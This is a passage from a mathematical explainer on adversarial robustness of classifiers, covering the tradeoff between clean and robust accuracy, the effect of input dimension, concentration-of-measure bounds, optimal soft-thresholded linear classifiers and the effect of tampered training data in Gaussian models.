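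The term in B captures the tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy. To withstand the attack, a classifier must rely on the strong feature when it conflicts with the weak ones. On clean data, the strong feature is wrong in every such conflict, so relying on it more lowers clean accuracy. The loss is small only because these conflicts are rare on clean data and common under attack.

With p = 0.95, the bound on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99.9% clean accuracy therefore has at most 1.9% robust accuracy. The bound rises to 19% at 99% clean accuracy, 76% at 96%, and 95% at 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this last bound for any budget below 1.

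A classifier can also reach, or almost reach, the 19% limit. Suppose it follows the strong feature on a random fifth of inputs and the average of the weak features on the rest, and that this average is almost never wrong on clean data. Its clean error is a fifth of 5%, or 1%, plus a negligible amount. Under an attack with a budget between 2η and 1, it is right on 95% of the random fifth and almost none of the other inputs, so its accuracy is about 19%.

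The conflict between accuracy and robustness is worse when the strong feature is less reliable. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives the bound on robust accuracy as 7δ/3, which corresponds to p = 0.7. At 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01), robust accuracy is at most 2.3%. If p were 1, there would be no conflict, because the strong feature alone would be perfectly accurate and robust.

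The same two equations give another limit on robust accuracy. The attacker can also leave the input unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy or the accuracy under the attack above. It therefore can't exceed their average, which is ½ + ½(2p − 1)(B − A). This average has a maximum of p, when B = 1 and A = 0. So when ε is at least 2η, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above p, however much clean accuracy it gives up.

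### All classifiers, not only linear ones

The proof does not depend on the form of the classifier, so it applies to a linear rule, a deep network and the most accurate classifier possible. More training data can't help, because the limit comes from the distribution. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) understate the result in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* by describing it as one about linear classifiers.

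On some other tasks, the limitation is specific to linear classifiers. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an example in which every coordinate equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise, and the budget is 0.5. A linear classifier that adds up enough coordinates is almost perfectly accurate on clean data. But each coordinate has a class mean of only 0.02, so the attack makes the average margin of any linear classifier negative. The attack causes no extra errors for a classifier that uses a single coordinate, but that classifier is wrong 49% of the time.

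A nonlinear classifier can solve this task by rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1 and adding the results. A change of less than 1 can't reverse a coordinate's sign, so rounding undoes the attack. With 22,500 coordinates, the rounded sum has the right sign about 99.9% of the time, with or without an attacker. Rounding doesn't help with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, because the attacked values look exactly like clean values from the other class.

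Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off seen in practice may come from using classifiers that are too simple. He constructs another task in which a robust classifier exists but needs exponentially more computation than an accurate one. He rejects the idea that no robust image classifier exists, because humans recognise images robustly. Tsipras and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by pointing out that humans are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because humans ignore the fragile features that machines use. Each example was built to make one explanation true, so neither can show which explanation applies to photographs.

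Morris and colleagues prove a more optimistic result for classifiers of unlimited flexibility. The boundary of the most robust classifier lies within order √ε of the most accurate boundary, or within order ε if that boundary is smooth. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2.1, because their result holds within a bounded region for smoothly varying class densities and is informative when ε is small, whereas the theorem takes ε to be at least the full distance between the two class means on every weak feature.

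### What the theorem assumes

The model's weak features needn't be normal or independent of one another, as long as a shift of 2η turns one class's distribution into the other's. But the strong feature must be independent of the weak ones given the label.

The bound also depends on which features the attacker can change. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) considers an attacker who can't change the first k features, and gives a bound of the same form with a probability p′ in place of p. If p′ were 0.99, for example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy could have up to 99% robust accuracy instead of 19%.

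The theorem's exact limit depends on the strong feature being binary, so it does not carry over to the Gaussian version, although the conflict between accuracy and robustness remains, as the first table shows. In the running example, the strong feature alone is right 97.7% of the time. With p = 0.977, the theorem would limit the classifier with s = 0.5, whose clean error is 0.54%, to a robust accuracy of 23%. Its actual robust accuracy at ε = 0.6 is 58%, even though the attacker moves the strong feature as well. The bound fails because a normal variable carries information in its size as well as its sign, whereas a binary feature gives equally strong evidence every time. A strong-feature value of 0.1 favours the +1 class by about 2 to 1, and a value of 1 favours it by about 3,000 to 1. A classifier can therefore rely on the strong feature only when its value is large, which adds few clean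 errors.

The most serious objection is that the attack in the proof usually fails to produce adversarial examples under the definition in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), which requires an altered input's original label to still be the most likely one under the data distribution. With p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d, a correct strong feature favours the original label by 19 to 1, but typical attacked weak features favour the other label by about 66 million to 1. A classifier that changes its answer is then responding sensibly to the evidence. The paper accepts that the conclusion depends on the definition. If the label is a fact that the attacker can't alter, such as whether an email is spam, the changed answer is still an error.

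The requirement that ε be at least 2η is therefore strong. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) offer a way to judge when a budget is too large for the data. They measure the share of inputs, m, that lie within ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary. The classifier with the lowest robust error loses at most m in clean accuracy. In the running example, m is 4.3% at ε = 0.2, so the loss is at most 4.3 percentage points. At ε = 0.6, m is 98%, and the bound is useless. Chowdhury and Urner propose letting the budget vary across inputs, so that a classifier has to resist larger changes only where the classes are further apart.

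## The effect of dimension at a fixed budget

Whether extra weak features help the attacker depends on how predictive each one is. If every new feature has the same class mean as the old ones, the robust error can rise or fall. If a fixed amount of information about the label is spread over more and more features, the robust error rises until almost every attack succeeds.

Both cases are easiest to follow for the classifier with s = 1, which averages the d weak features and ignores the strong one. The formula for the robust error then simplifies to

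robust error = Φ( (ε − η)√d ).

With η = 0.3, the classifier that is most accurate on clean data also relies mostly on the weak features. It puts 65% of its weight on them when d = 25, 88% when d = 100 and 97% when d = 400.

### Features that keep their mean

Suppose each weak feature has η = 0.3, however many there are.

| Weak features d | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.2 | Robust error, ε = 0.3 | Robust error, ε = 0.4 |
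|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.7% | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.13% | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 400 | about 1 in a billion | 2.3% | 50% | 98% |

Adding features lowers the robust error when the budget ε is below η and raises it when ε is above η. The budgets needed to misclassify individual inputs have mean η and standard deviation 1/√d, so they concentrate around η as d grows, and the S-curve approaches a step. With η = 0.3 and 100,000 features, the robust error is below 0.1% at ε = 0.29 and above 99.9% at ε = 0.31.

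### A fixed signal shared among more features

Now suppose that η shrinks as features are added, so that η = c/√d for some constant c. The average of the weak features then lies c standard deviations from zero at any d. The clean error stays at Φ(−c), while the robust error is

robust error = Φ( ε√d − c ).

With c = 3, the weak features at d = 100 are those of the running example. The table uses a budget of 0.1.

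| Weak features d | Class mean η | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.13% | 16% |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.13% | 50% |
| 2,500 | 0.06 | 0.13% | 98% |

All four classifiers have the same accuracy on clean data. The attack moves each feature by 0.1 in every row, but the class mean it must offset in each feature falls from 0.3 to 0.06. Since ε₅₀ is now c/√d, quadrupling the number of features halves the budget the attacker needs.

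Using the strong feature as well delays the rise in robust error but doesn't prevent it. The most accurate classifier on all the features has a clean error of 0.016% at every d. Its robust error at ε = 0.1 is 0.4% with 100 weak features, 16% with 900 and 75% with 2,500. Together, the weak features carry no more information when there are 2,500 of them than when there are 100, but their share of the L1 norm of the classifier's weights rises from 88% to 97%.

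Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, find that extra features can make a linear regression model, which predicts a number instead of a class, either more robust or more brittle. Under some conditions, the norm of the weights grows with the number of features, so the error under attack grows without limit even though the ordinary test error goes to zero.

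*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects to Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many tiny changes add up. It argues that the score also grows with dimension, so a small fixed budget need not be enough. This objection holds when the features keep their mean, but not when they share a fixed signal. If every weight is 1, the attack lowers the margin by εd. When the features keep their mean, the average margin is ηd, which grows just as fast. When they share a fixed signal, the average margin is only c√d, so the attack eventually overtakes it. The same happens whenever η shrinks towards zero as d grows. The paper also states as a theorem that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples under such budgets, which is too strong, since Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier of 3s and 7s had a robust error of 99%.

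### Attacks of limited Euclidean length

If the attacker instead has a budget ε₂ for the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the averaging classifier's robust error is Φ(ε₂ − η√d). When the features share a fixed signal, this becomes

robust error = Φ( ε₂ − c ),

which doesn't depend on d. With c = 3 and ε₂ = 1 it is 2.3% for 100 features and for 2,500. When the features keep a mean of 0.3, the same attack gets weaker as features are added: the robust error is 31% at d = 25, 2.3% at d = 100 and less than one in a million at d = 400.

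The growth in the earlier table therefore comes from the shape of the L-infinity budget. The allowed perturbations fill a cube. As d grows, the cube's faces stay at distance ε from its center, but its corners move out to distance ε√d. When the weights are equal, the worst perturbation is a corner, and it points in the same direction as the best Euclidean attack. An L-infinity attack with ε = 0.1 is then as strong as a Euclidean attack of length 1 when there are 100 features, and of length 5 when there are 2,500.

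Neither a fixed L-infinity budget nor a fixed Euclidean budget is obviously the right way to hold the attacker's strength constant as d grows. The typical length of the noise in an input is √d, and the distance to the corners of the L-infinity cube also grows in proportion to √d. The corners therefore stay at the same fraction of the noise length, while a fixed Euclidean budget becomes a smaller fraction of it.

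Theorists who let d go to infinity usually shrink the L-infinity budget to keep the problem from becoming trivial. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* takes ε proportional to 1/d. The data coordinates in that paper have a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the budget measured in standard deviations shrinks as 1/√d. Putting ε = k/√d into the formula above gives Φ(k − c) at every d. In the limit, the attack would have no effect if the budget shrank faster and would flip every answer if it shrank more slowly. For Euclidean attacks the paper takes ε proportional to 1/√d, which is a constant number of standard deviations.

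These units matter when applying the asymptotic results to a real budget. With 100,000 features, k = 1 means moving each feature by only 0.003 standard deviations. The units also explain the paper's finding that, for a typical predictor, even Euclidean attacks of fixed length become more likely to succeed as d grows. The noise in each coordinate shrinks as d grows, so the same length equals more standard deviations.

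### Sparse weights

With independent unit noise, the attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ standard deviations. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √d for equal weights and about 0.8√d for weights drawn from a normal distribution, so the effect of dimension doesn't require equal weights. But in a sparse classifier, most weights are zero. If only k are nonzero, the ratio is at most √k, however many features the classifier ignores. For example, the strong-feature classifier of the running example has a robust error of 3.6% at ε = 0.1, whether there are 100 weak features or 2,500.

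Sparsity is useful only if a few features carry enough of the signal. Suppose 2,500 features share a signal with c = 3. Averaging only 100 of them instead of all 2,500 lowers the robust error at ε = 0.1 from 98% to 66%, but raises the clean error from 0.13% to 27%. Where good sparse solutions exist, training can find them. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that fitting a linear regression against L-infinity attacks gives sparse weights.

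### Correlated noise

The calculations so far assume that the noise in one weak feature is independent of the noise in the others. If every pair has correlation r instead, the variance of their average is

r + (1 − r)/d,

and the r never averages out. With r = 0.1, η = 0.3 and d = 100, the standard deviation of the average is 0.33 instead of 0.1. The clean error is 18%, not 0.13%, and it stays above 17% however many features are added. In effect, the hundred correlated features are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than ten.

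With the correlation, ε₅₀ stays at 0.3, but the error curve is much flatter. At the running example's budget of 0.6, the robust error is 82% instead of 99.9%. The step at ε = η also disappears. At ε = 0.4, the robust error never exceeds about 62%, even with unlimited features.

When the features share a fixed signal, correlation has a larger effect. Increasing d from 100 to 900 lowers η from 0.3 to 0.1 but barely reduces the noise in the average, so the clean error rises from 18% to 38%. Accuracy can therefore stay constant while vulnerability grows only if the noise is independent, or nearly so.

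However, correlation can also make a classifier more fragile if the classifier uses it to cancel noise. Suppose two features have unit noise and a correlation of 0.99, with class means of 0.3 for the first and 0 for the second. The first feature alone gives a clean error of 38%. Subtracting the second removes most of the noise and cuts the clean error to 1.7%. But the subtraction also doubles the L1 norm, which halves ε₅₀ to 0.15 and raises the robust error at ε = 0.3 from 50% to 98%. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* includes a similar comparison for a covariance matrix with a few high-variance directions and many low-variance ones. When two predictors are equally well aligned with the truth, the one that places its remaining weight on the low-variance directions is more vulnerable.

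### Adding pixels to an image

When a camera records the same scene on a finer grid, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value. The extra pixels are therefore not independent features, since they largely repeat the signal and noise of the old ones.

The extreme case is exact repetition. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) enlarged images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies. They proved that the best possible robustness stays the same if a Euclidean attack budget is also multiplied by b. An L-infinity budget doesn't need to change. An attacker can do as well as on the original image by changing all the copies of a pixel equally, but can't do better if the classifier averages each block.

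Networks trained in the ordinary way became far easier to fool as the images grew, but adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. The Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool them doubled each time the image's side doubled. For these images, then, the extra vulnerability came from the training, not the data.

Real high-resolution images also contain detail that smaller versions lack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures to several sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side. They trained separate networks at each size and attacked them with perturbations measured by Euclidean length. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change per pixel needed for 90% of attacks to succeed fell by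 a factor of about 6 to more than 20 from the smallest images to the largest.

The number of pixels increased 39-fold over that range. The mean squared change needed to fool the best classifier would have stayed the same if the extra pixels were copies, and fallen 39-fold if they were independent features sharing a fixed signal. The measurements lie between the two, as one might expect if the pixels are partly redundant. But the experiment with enlarged digits shows that training alone can produce a decline, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the images or the networks caused the decline they measured.

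### Limits for every classifier

A separate proposed explanation for adversarial examples uses high-dimensional geometry and does not assume a linear classifier. It relies on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that has a substantial share of the probability. If that set consists of the inputs a classifier gets wrong, almost every input is close to an error.

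For a Gaussian class with independent unit noise, the argument has an exact form. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among error regions with the same probability, one with a flat boundary has the least probability within a given distance of it. Any classifier with clean error Φ(−c) on the class therefore has robust error of at least Φ(ε₂ − c) under a Euclidean budget of ε₂. The averaging classifier achieves this bound. Dobriban and colleagues use the same inequality to derive the most robust classifiers for Euclidean attacks.

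The dimension d doesn't appear in that bound. It does appear in a theorem from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), but only because of the units. The task there is to tell which of two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on. If a model misclassifies a fixed share of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√n. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the bound is again a fixed number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the average distance is at most about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart.

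Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from these spheres. It made no errors on 20 million test points, but an attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points.

Their theorem assumes that the points are spread uniformly over the sphere, that distance is Euclidean, and that the model makes some initial errors. Without errors, the limit doesn't apply. For example, a rule that checks whether a point's length is below 1.15 is always right, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can make it wrong. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect, robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the negative result to every space with strong enough concentration, but also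 requires a constant initial error, such as 1%.

Shafahi and colleagues removed the need for initial errors. They consider images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and make three assumptions: the classifier labels every point in the cube, it assigns at most half of the cube's volume to the class in question, and the probability density of that class never exceeds some number U. A random input from the class is then either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε₂ of a point with a different answer, with probability at least

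1 − U·exp(−πε₂²) / (2πε₂).

This version is from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who correct a misprint in the original statement. If each of two classes is spread evenly over half of the cube, U is 2, and the probability at ε₂ = 1 is at least 98.6%. In an image with 10,000 pixel values, a perturbation of that length changes each value by only 0.01 if it is spread equally over them.

The guarantee for an L-infinity attack is much weaker because it is the same as for a Euclidean attack of length ε, and ε is less than 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that a better proof couldn't strengthen it much, since some regions of the cube nearly attain the bound. If a sparse classifier looks at only one pixel, the attacker gains nothing by changing the others, so no theorem about all classifiers can reproduce the growth with √d seen for the averaging classifier.

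The assumption about U is the least realistic. If a class uses only half the range of each of n pixels, its density must reach at least 2ⁿ somewhere. The guarantee then gives no useful bound until the typical change per pixel is about 0.47, nearly half the full range. Correlated pixels confine a class to an even smaller part of the cube, so correlation is a problem for the concentration argument on real images, as it is for the independence assumption in the linear model.

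Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by estimating the volume of a box that encloses each class of images. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew, and at the perturbation sizes that fooled their networks, the guaranteed probability was below zero. Their estimates are rough because they had too few images and had to add flipped, rotated and cropped copies. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a classifier can resist Euclidean attacks only if at least one class has most of its probability in a very small volume. This condition isn't sufficient, because the classes must also lie far enough apart.

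Gilmer and colleagues checked how far their limit applies to handwritten digits. They constructed a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the images as errors and leaves the average image 6.59 away from the nearest error. An ordinary convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone can't account for the network's weakness. The larger distance is possible because the images vary far more in some directions than in others, and the constructed boundary cuts across a direction of large variation. A boundary across a direction of small variation had an error rate of 0.01% but an average distance of 0.084. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration directly from samples of real datasets and likewise concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

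## The most robust linear classifier for a given budget

At ε = 0.2 the best classifier in the running example puts about three quarters of its weight on the weak features, and at ε = 0.6 it puts none there. When the noise in the features is independent, one rule gives the best weights at every budget. For clean data, the best weight is the feature's class mean divided by its variance. Under attack, we shrink each class mean towards zero by ε before dividing, and drop any feature whose mean reaches zero:

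w_j ∝ sign(μ_j) · max(|μ_j| − ε, 0) / σ_j².

Statisticians call this way of shrinking and dropping soft thresholding. It gives the lowest robust error any linear classifier can have,

minimum robust error = Φ( −√( Σ_j max(|μ_j| − ε, 0)² / σ_j² ) ).

### Deriving the weights

The robust error is Φ(−R), where

R = (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / σ_w

is the average margin left after the attack, in standard deviations. We want the weights that make R as large as possible.

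Each weight should have the same sign as its feature's class mean, because flipping a wrong sign raises w·μ without changing the L1 norm or the noise. The numerator of R is then the sum of |w_j|(|μ_j| − ε) over all features. A nonzero weight on a feature with |μ_j| ≤ ε adds noise without raising this sum, so the best weight for that feature is zero, provided that some other feature has a mean larger than ε in magnitude.

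Write m_j for max(|μ_j| − ε, 0), the part of each mean that survives the attack. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products a_j·b_j is at most √(Σa_j²) times √(Σb_j²). Taking a_j = |w_j|σ_j and b_j = m_j/σ_j gives

Σ_j |w_j| m_j ≤ σ_w · √( Σ_j m_j²/σ_j² ).

Dividing both sides by σ_w shows that R can't exceed the square root on the right. R equals this bound when a_j is proportional to b_j, which means |w_j| ∝ m_j/σ_j².

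If ε is at least as large as every class mean, no feature remains useful under attack. Every linear classifier with its boundary through the origin then has a robust error of at least one half, so a classifier that gives the same answer to every input does at least as well.

The rule compares a feature's mean with ε and ignores how reliable the feature is. At ε = 0.1, it drops a feature with mean 0.1 and noise 0.01, even though that feature has the right sign practically every time. It keeps a feature with mean 1 and noise 10, which has the right sign only 54% of the time. The number of weak features makes no difference either, so a million features with mean 0.3 all drop out at ε = 0.3.

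In the running example, the strong feature gets a weight of 4(1 − ε) and each weak feature gets 0.3 − ε, or zero once ε reaches 0.3. At ε = 0.2 the weights are 3.2 and 0.1, so the hundred weak features account for 10 of the total 13.2, a weak share of 0.76. The sum in the error formula is 2.56 + 1 = 3.56, its square root is 1.89, and the robust error is 3.0%. At ε = 0.6 only the strong feature has a nonzero weight. The sum is 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and the robust error is 21.2%, the same as for the strong-feature classifier.

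### Unequal classes and correlated noise

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) proved the rule for equally common classes in a lemma in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, a paper mainly about a training method that makes labels slightly less certain. One line in the appendix omits the noise variances, but they are correct in the lemma. Dobriban and colleagues credit them with this case and extend it to unequally common classes in their Theorem 6.3. The theorem assumes that every feature has the same noise, while the lemma allows the noise to vary, so neither result is a special case of the other.

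If a share π of inputs belongs to the +1 class, the classifier in Theorem 6.3 still uses the soft-thresholded weights and predicts +1 when w·x exceeds ½·ln((1 − π)/π). If we divide the weights by the noise variance and 20% of inputs belong to the +1 class, this rule gives the boundary of 0.43 found earlier for the strong-feature classifier.

When the noise is correlated, no such formula exists in general. Goibert and Dohmatob show that finding the best weights then means finding the shift z, with every |z_j| ≤ ε, that minimises

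(μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z),

and setting w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ − z). This is a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly, but the answer can differ a lot from shrinking each mean separately. Take the pair of features from the last section, with means of 0.3 and 0, unit noise and a correlation of 0.99. Soft thresholding would always drop the feature with mean 0. At ε = 0.1, however, the best classifier subtracts it with nearly full weight to cancel noise, which gives a robust error of 23.5% instead of 42%. Only at a budget of about 0.15 does the feature drop out.

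### No classifier of any kind does better

When the Gaussian classes share a covariance matrix, a short proof shows that no nonlinear classifier resists the attack better than the best linear one. On other data a nonlinear classifier can do better, as in Nakkiran's example, where rounding the inputs undoes the attack.

As noted earlier, any classifier's robust error is at least its clean error after an allowed shift of the class means. If the attacker shifts them from ±μ to ±(μ − z), with every |z_j| ≤ ε, that clean error can't be lower than the Bayes error, the lowest possible error for telling the two shifted Gaussians apart. For equally common classes with independent noise, the Bayes error is

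Φ( −√( Σ_j (μ_j − z_j)²/σ_j² ) ).

The attacker maximizes this bound by making each |μ_j − z_j| as small as possible. To do this, it moves every mean towards zero by ε, stopping at zero if it gets there, which leaves m_j. The bound is then Φ(−√(Σ_j m_j²/σ_j²)). The soft-thresholding classifier attains it, so no classifier, linear or not, has a lower robust error.

At ε = 0.6, the attacker in this proof moves each weak feature's mean by only 0.3, half the budget, because this brings the mean to zero and makes the weak features useless to any classifier. Moving it by the full 0.6 would give the weak features a mean of 0.3 towards the wrong class. That would ruin a classifier that relies on their original direction, but one with its weights on them reversed would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

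Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, reached the result using optimal transport, which studies the best way to match one distribution to another. If an attacker can turn an input from one class and an input from the other into the same point, any classifier gets at most one of the two right. Pairing off as many such inputs as possible therefore gives a lower bound on the robust error. For two equally common Gaussian classes, they show that the best pairing comes from shifting each class by a constant and matching the inputs that then coincide. Their Theorem 2 covers any shared covariance matrix and any attack whose allowed perturbations form a closed convex set symmetric about zero, which includes L-infinity and Euclidean budgets.

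Dobriban and colleagues attribute the more direct argument, which shifts the class means, to Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, who used it for balanced classes in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*. It also works when one class is more common. The best classifier for the shifted Gaussians then has the weights and threshold of Theorem 6.3, and its robust error on the original data equals its clean error on the shifted data. Dobriban and colleagues state the theorem only for linear classifiers, but the same two steps extend it to all classifiers.

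The argument fails for three classes. Dobriban and colleagues consider three Gaussians on a line and give an example in which no shift of the means yields a bound that matches the best classifier they know. They conjecture that two parallel boundaries are still optimal, but can prove it only in special cases.

A new effect with three classes is that the most robust classifier may never predict the middle one. Suppose the classes are equally common, with means at −1, 0 and 1 and unit noise. On clean data the best boundaries are at −0.5 and 0.5, with an error of 41%. At ε = 0.3 that classifier has a robust error of 56%, compared with 49.5% for a classifier that never predicts the middle class. A middle region narrower than 2ε is useless because the attacker can push every input out of it, and it makes the neighbouring classes easier to attack. The best middle region is therefore either wider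 than 2ε or absent, and a tiny change in the class proportions can switch the best classifier between the two.

### The accuracy–robustness frontier

With two classes, the best weights change smoothly with the attacker's budget ε. For a fixed ε, each linear classifier has a clean error and an error under attack, and it is on the frontier if no other linear classifier has a lower value for one error without a higher value for the other. The frontier shows how much clean accuracy a linear classifier must lose to become more robust.

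They turn out to be the classifiers that are most robust for some budget between 0 and ε. Let C = w·μ/σ_w be the average clean margin in standard deviations, so that the clean error is Φ(−C). For any λ between 0 and 1, the weighted average of C and R is

(1 − λ)C + λR = (w·μ − λε‖w‖₁) / σ_w,

which is just R for the smaller budget λε. The classifier that is most robust at λε maximises this average, so no other linear classifier can match it on one error and beat it on the other. As λ goes from 0 to 1, these classifiers trace the whole frontier.

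The table gives the error rates in the running example for classifiers that are optimal at different budgets.

| Budget at which it is optimal | Weak share s | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.2 | Robust error, ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.016% | 4.3% | 98.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.018% | 3.5% | 95.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.051% | 3.0% | 81.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.22% | 3.3% | 57.5% |
| 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.4% | 4.8% | 27.9% |
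| 0.3 to 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 21.2% |

Against an attacker with ε = 0.2, the frontier consists of the top three rows, because the lower rows have higher clean and robust errors than the third. Going from the most accurate classifier to the most robust one raises the clean error by only 0.035 percentage points and lowers the robust error by 1.3 points. The classifier for half the budget gets about 60% of that reduction with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

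Against ε = 0.6, every classifier in the table is on the frontier. Most of the change in both errors occurs between the classifiers suited to budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, as the weak features lose their remaining weight. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. The strong-feature classifier makes fewer errors overall than the most accurate one if an attacker alters more than about 3% of the inputs.

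A nonlinear classifier can do slightly better in the middle of this frontier. For example, one classifier uses the sign of the strong feature when its absolute value is at least 0.49, and the sign of the average weak feature otherwise. Its clean error is 0.16% and its robust error at ε = 0.6 is 57.1%, both lower than in the fourth row of the table. No classifier can do better at the ends of the frontier, because soft thresholding is optimal among all classifiers there.

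### When accuracy and robustness don't conflict

If the attacker has a budget ε₂ for the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and every feature has the same independent noise σ, the robust error of a linear classifier for two equally common classes is

Φ( ε₂/σ − w·μ/(σ‖w‖₂) ).

The attack adds the same ε₂/σ for every classifier, so the weights that minimise the clean error also minimise the robust error, whatever the budget.

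Dobriban and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that this changes when one class is more common. The best weights remain proportional to μ, but the best threshold moves further from zero as the budget grows. They illustrate it with class means one unit from the origin, unit noise, a +1 class that makes up 20% of inputs and a budget of 0.5. The threshold that minimises the clean error is 0.69, which gives a clean error of 11.2% and a robust error of 20.8%. The threshold that minimises the robust error is twice as large, and gives 13.7% and 18.6%. (Always answering −1 would give 20% for both, so under attack the most accurate classifier is worse than one that ignores its input.)

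For these attacks, the frontier holds for every kind of classifier, including a deep network with unlimited data. Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for any classifier, some linear classifier with weights μ is at least as good on both errors. Their proof uses the isoperimetric inequality from the last section.

Unequal noise brings the conflict back even when the classes are balanced. Minimising the expression with Σ⁻¹ above over shifts of limited Euclidean length gives weights proportional to

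μ_j / (σ_j² + κ),

where κ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. This never drops a feature. It reduces the advantage of features with little noise, because under a large Euclidean attack the size of a feature's mean matters more than its noise.

In the running example, the strong feature has less noise than the weak ones, so the best classifier relies more on the weak features under a Euclidean attack, whereas it must abandon them under an L-infinity attack of 0.6. At ε₂ = 1.7, κ is 1 and the best weak share is 0.95, up from 0.88. Compared with the most accurate classifier, the clean error doubles from 0.016% to 0.032%, and the robust error falls from 10.6% to 6.0%.

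Bhagoji and colleagues attribute non-robust features to a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the norm that describes the data's noise. The formula for the robust error supports this. If the attacker's budget in each direction were proportional to the noise in that direction, the attack would lower R by the same amount for every classifier, and there would be no conflict when the classes are balanced.

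An exact match isn't always necessary, however. With balanced classes and independent noise, accuracy and robustness to an L-infinity attack don't conflict if all the useful features have class means of the same size. Soft thresholding then shrinks all the means in the same proportion, so the classifier's predictions don't change until ε reaches that size. If the running example had only its hundred weak features, averaging them would be both the most accurate and the most robust choice at every budget below 0.3. The full example has a conflict because the same ε removes a larger fraction of a mean of 0.3 than of a mean of 1.

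### When the class means are wrong

Soft thresholding protects a classifier only if it is applied to the true means. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) study the effect of tampering with the training data. Their Gaussian model has one strong feature and many weak ones, like the running example, but with equal noise in every feature.

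The harmful change moves every training input by ε in the direction of its own class, so all the class means appear larger by ε than they are. In the running example with ε = 0.6, the strong mean would appear to be 1.6 and the weak ones 0.9. The learner shrinks them by 0.6, which gives the true means of 1 and 0.3, and so it chooses the weights that are best for clean data. Although it has optimised for robustness at ε = 0.6, it ends up with the classifier that an attack of that size defeats 98% of the time.

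The learner has to shrink the means by at least ε + η, here 0.9, to remove the weak features. Tao and colleagues prove that any smaller budget leaves all the weak features in use. They also prove that a budget of 2ε is enough for any data distribution, because it covers both the change to the training data and the later attack. In the running example, a budget of 1.2 shrinks the apparent strong mean from 1.6 to 0.4 and removes the weak features.

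Moving the training inputs towards the opposite class does less harm in this model. At ε = 0.4, the apparent means would be 0.6 and −0.1, and shrinking them by 0.4 leaves only the strong feature, which is the correct result. But once ε reaches half the strong feature's mean, shrinking removes that feature too, leaving the learner with no features to use.

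## What standard and adversarial training learn from finite data

Soft thresholding requires the true class means, but a learner normally has only examples. Standard training minimises a loss on those examples, and adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst allowed perturbation of each one. With unlimited data from the running example, standard training finds the classifier that has almost no clean error but 98% robust error at ε = 0.6. Adversarial training at the same ε finds the strong-feature classifier, whose robust error is 21.2%. With only ten or twenty training inputs, adversarial training does much worse.

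### Training with unlimited data

A soft-margin support vector machine minimises the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. An input adds nothing to the loss once its margin reaches 1.

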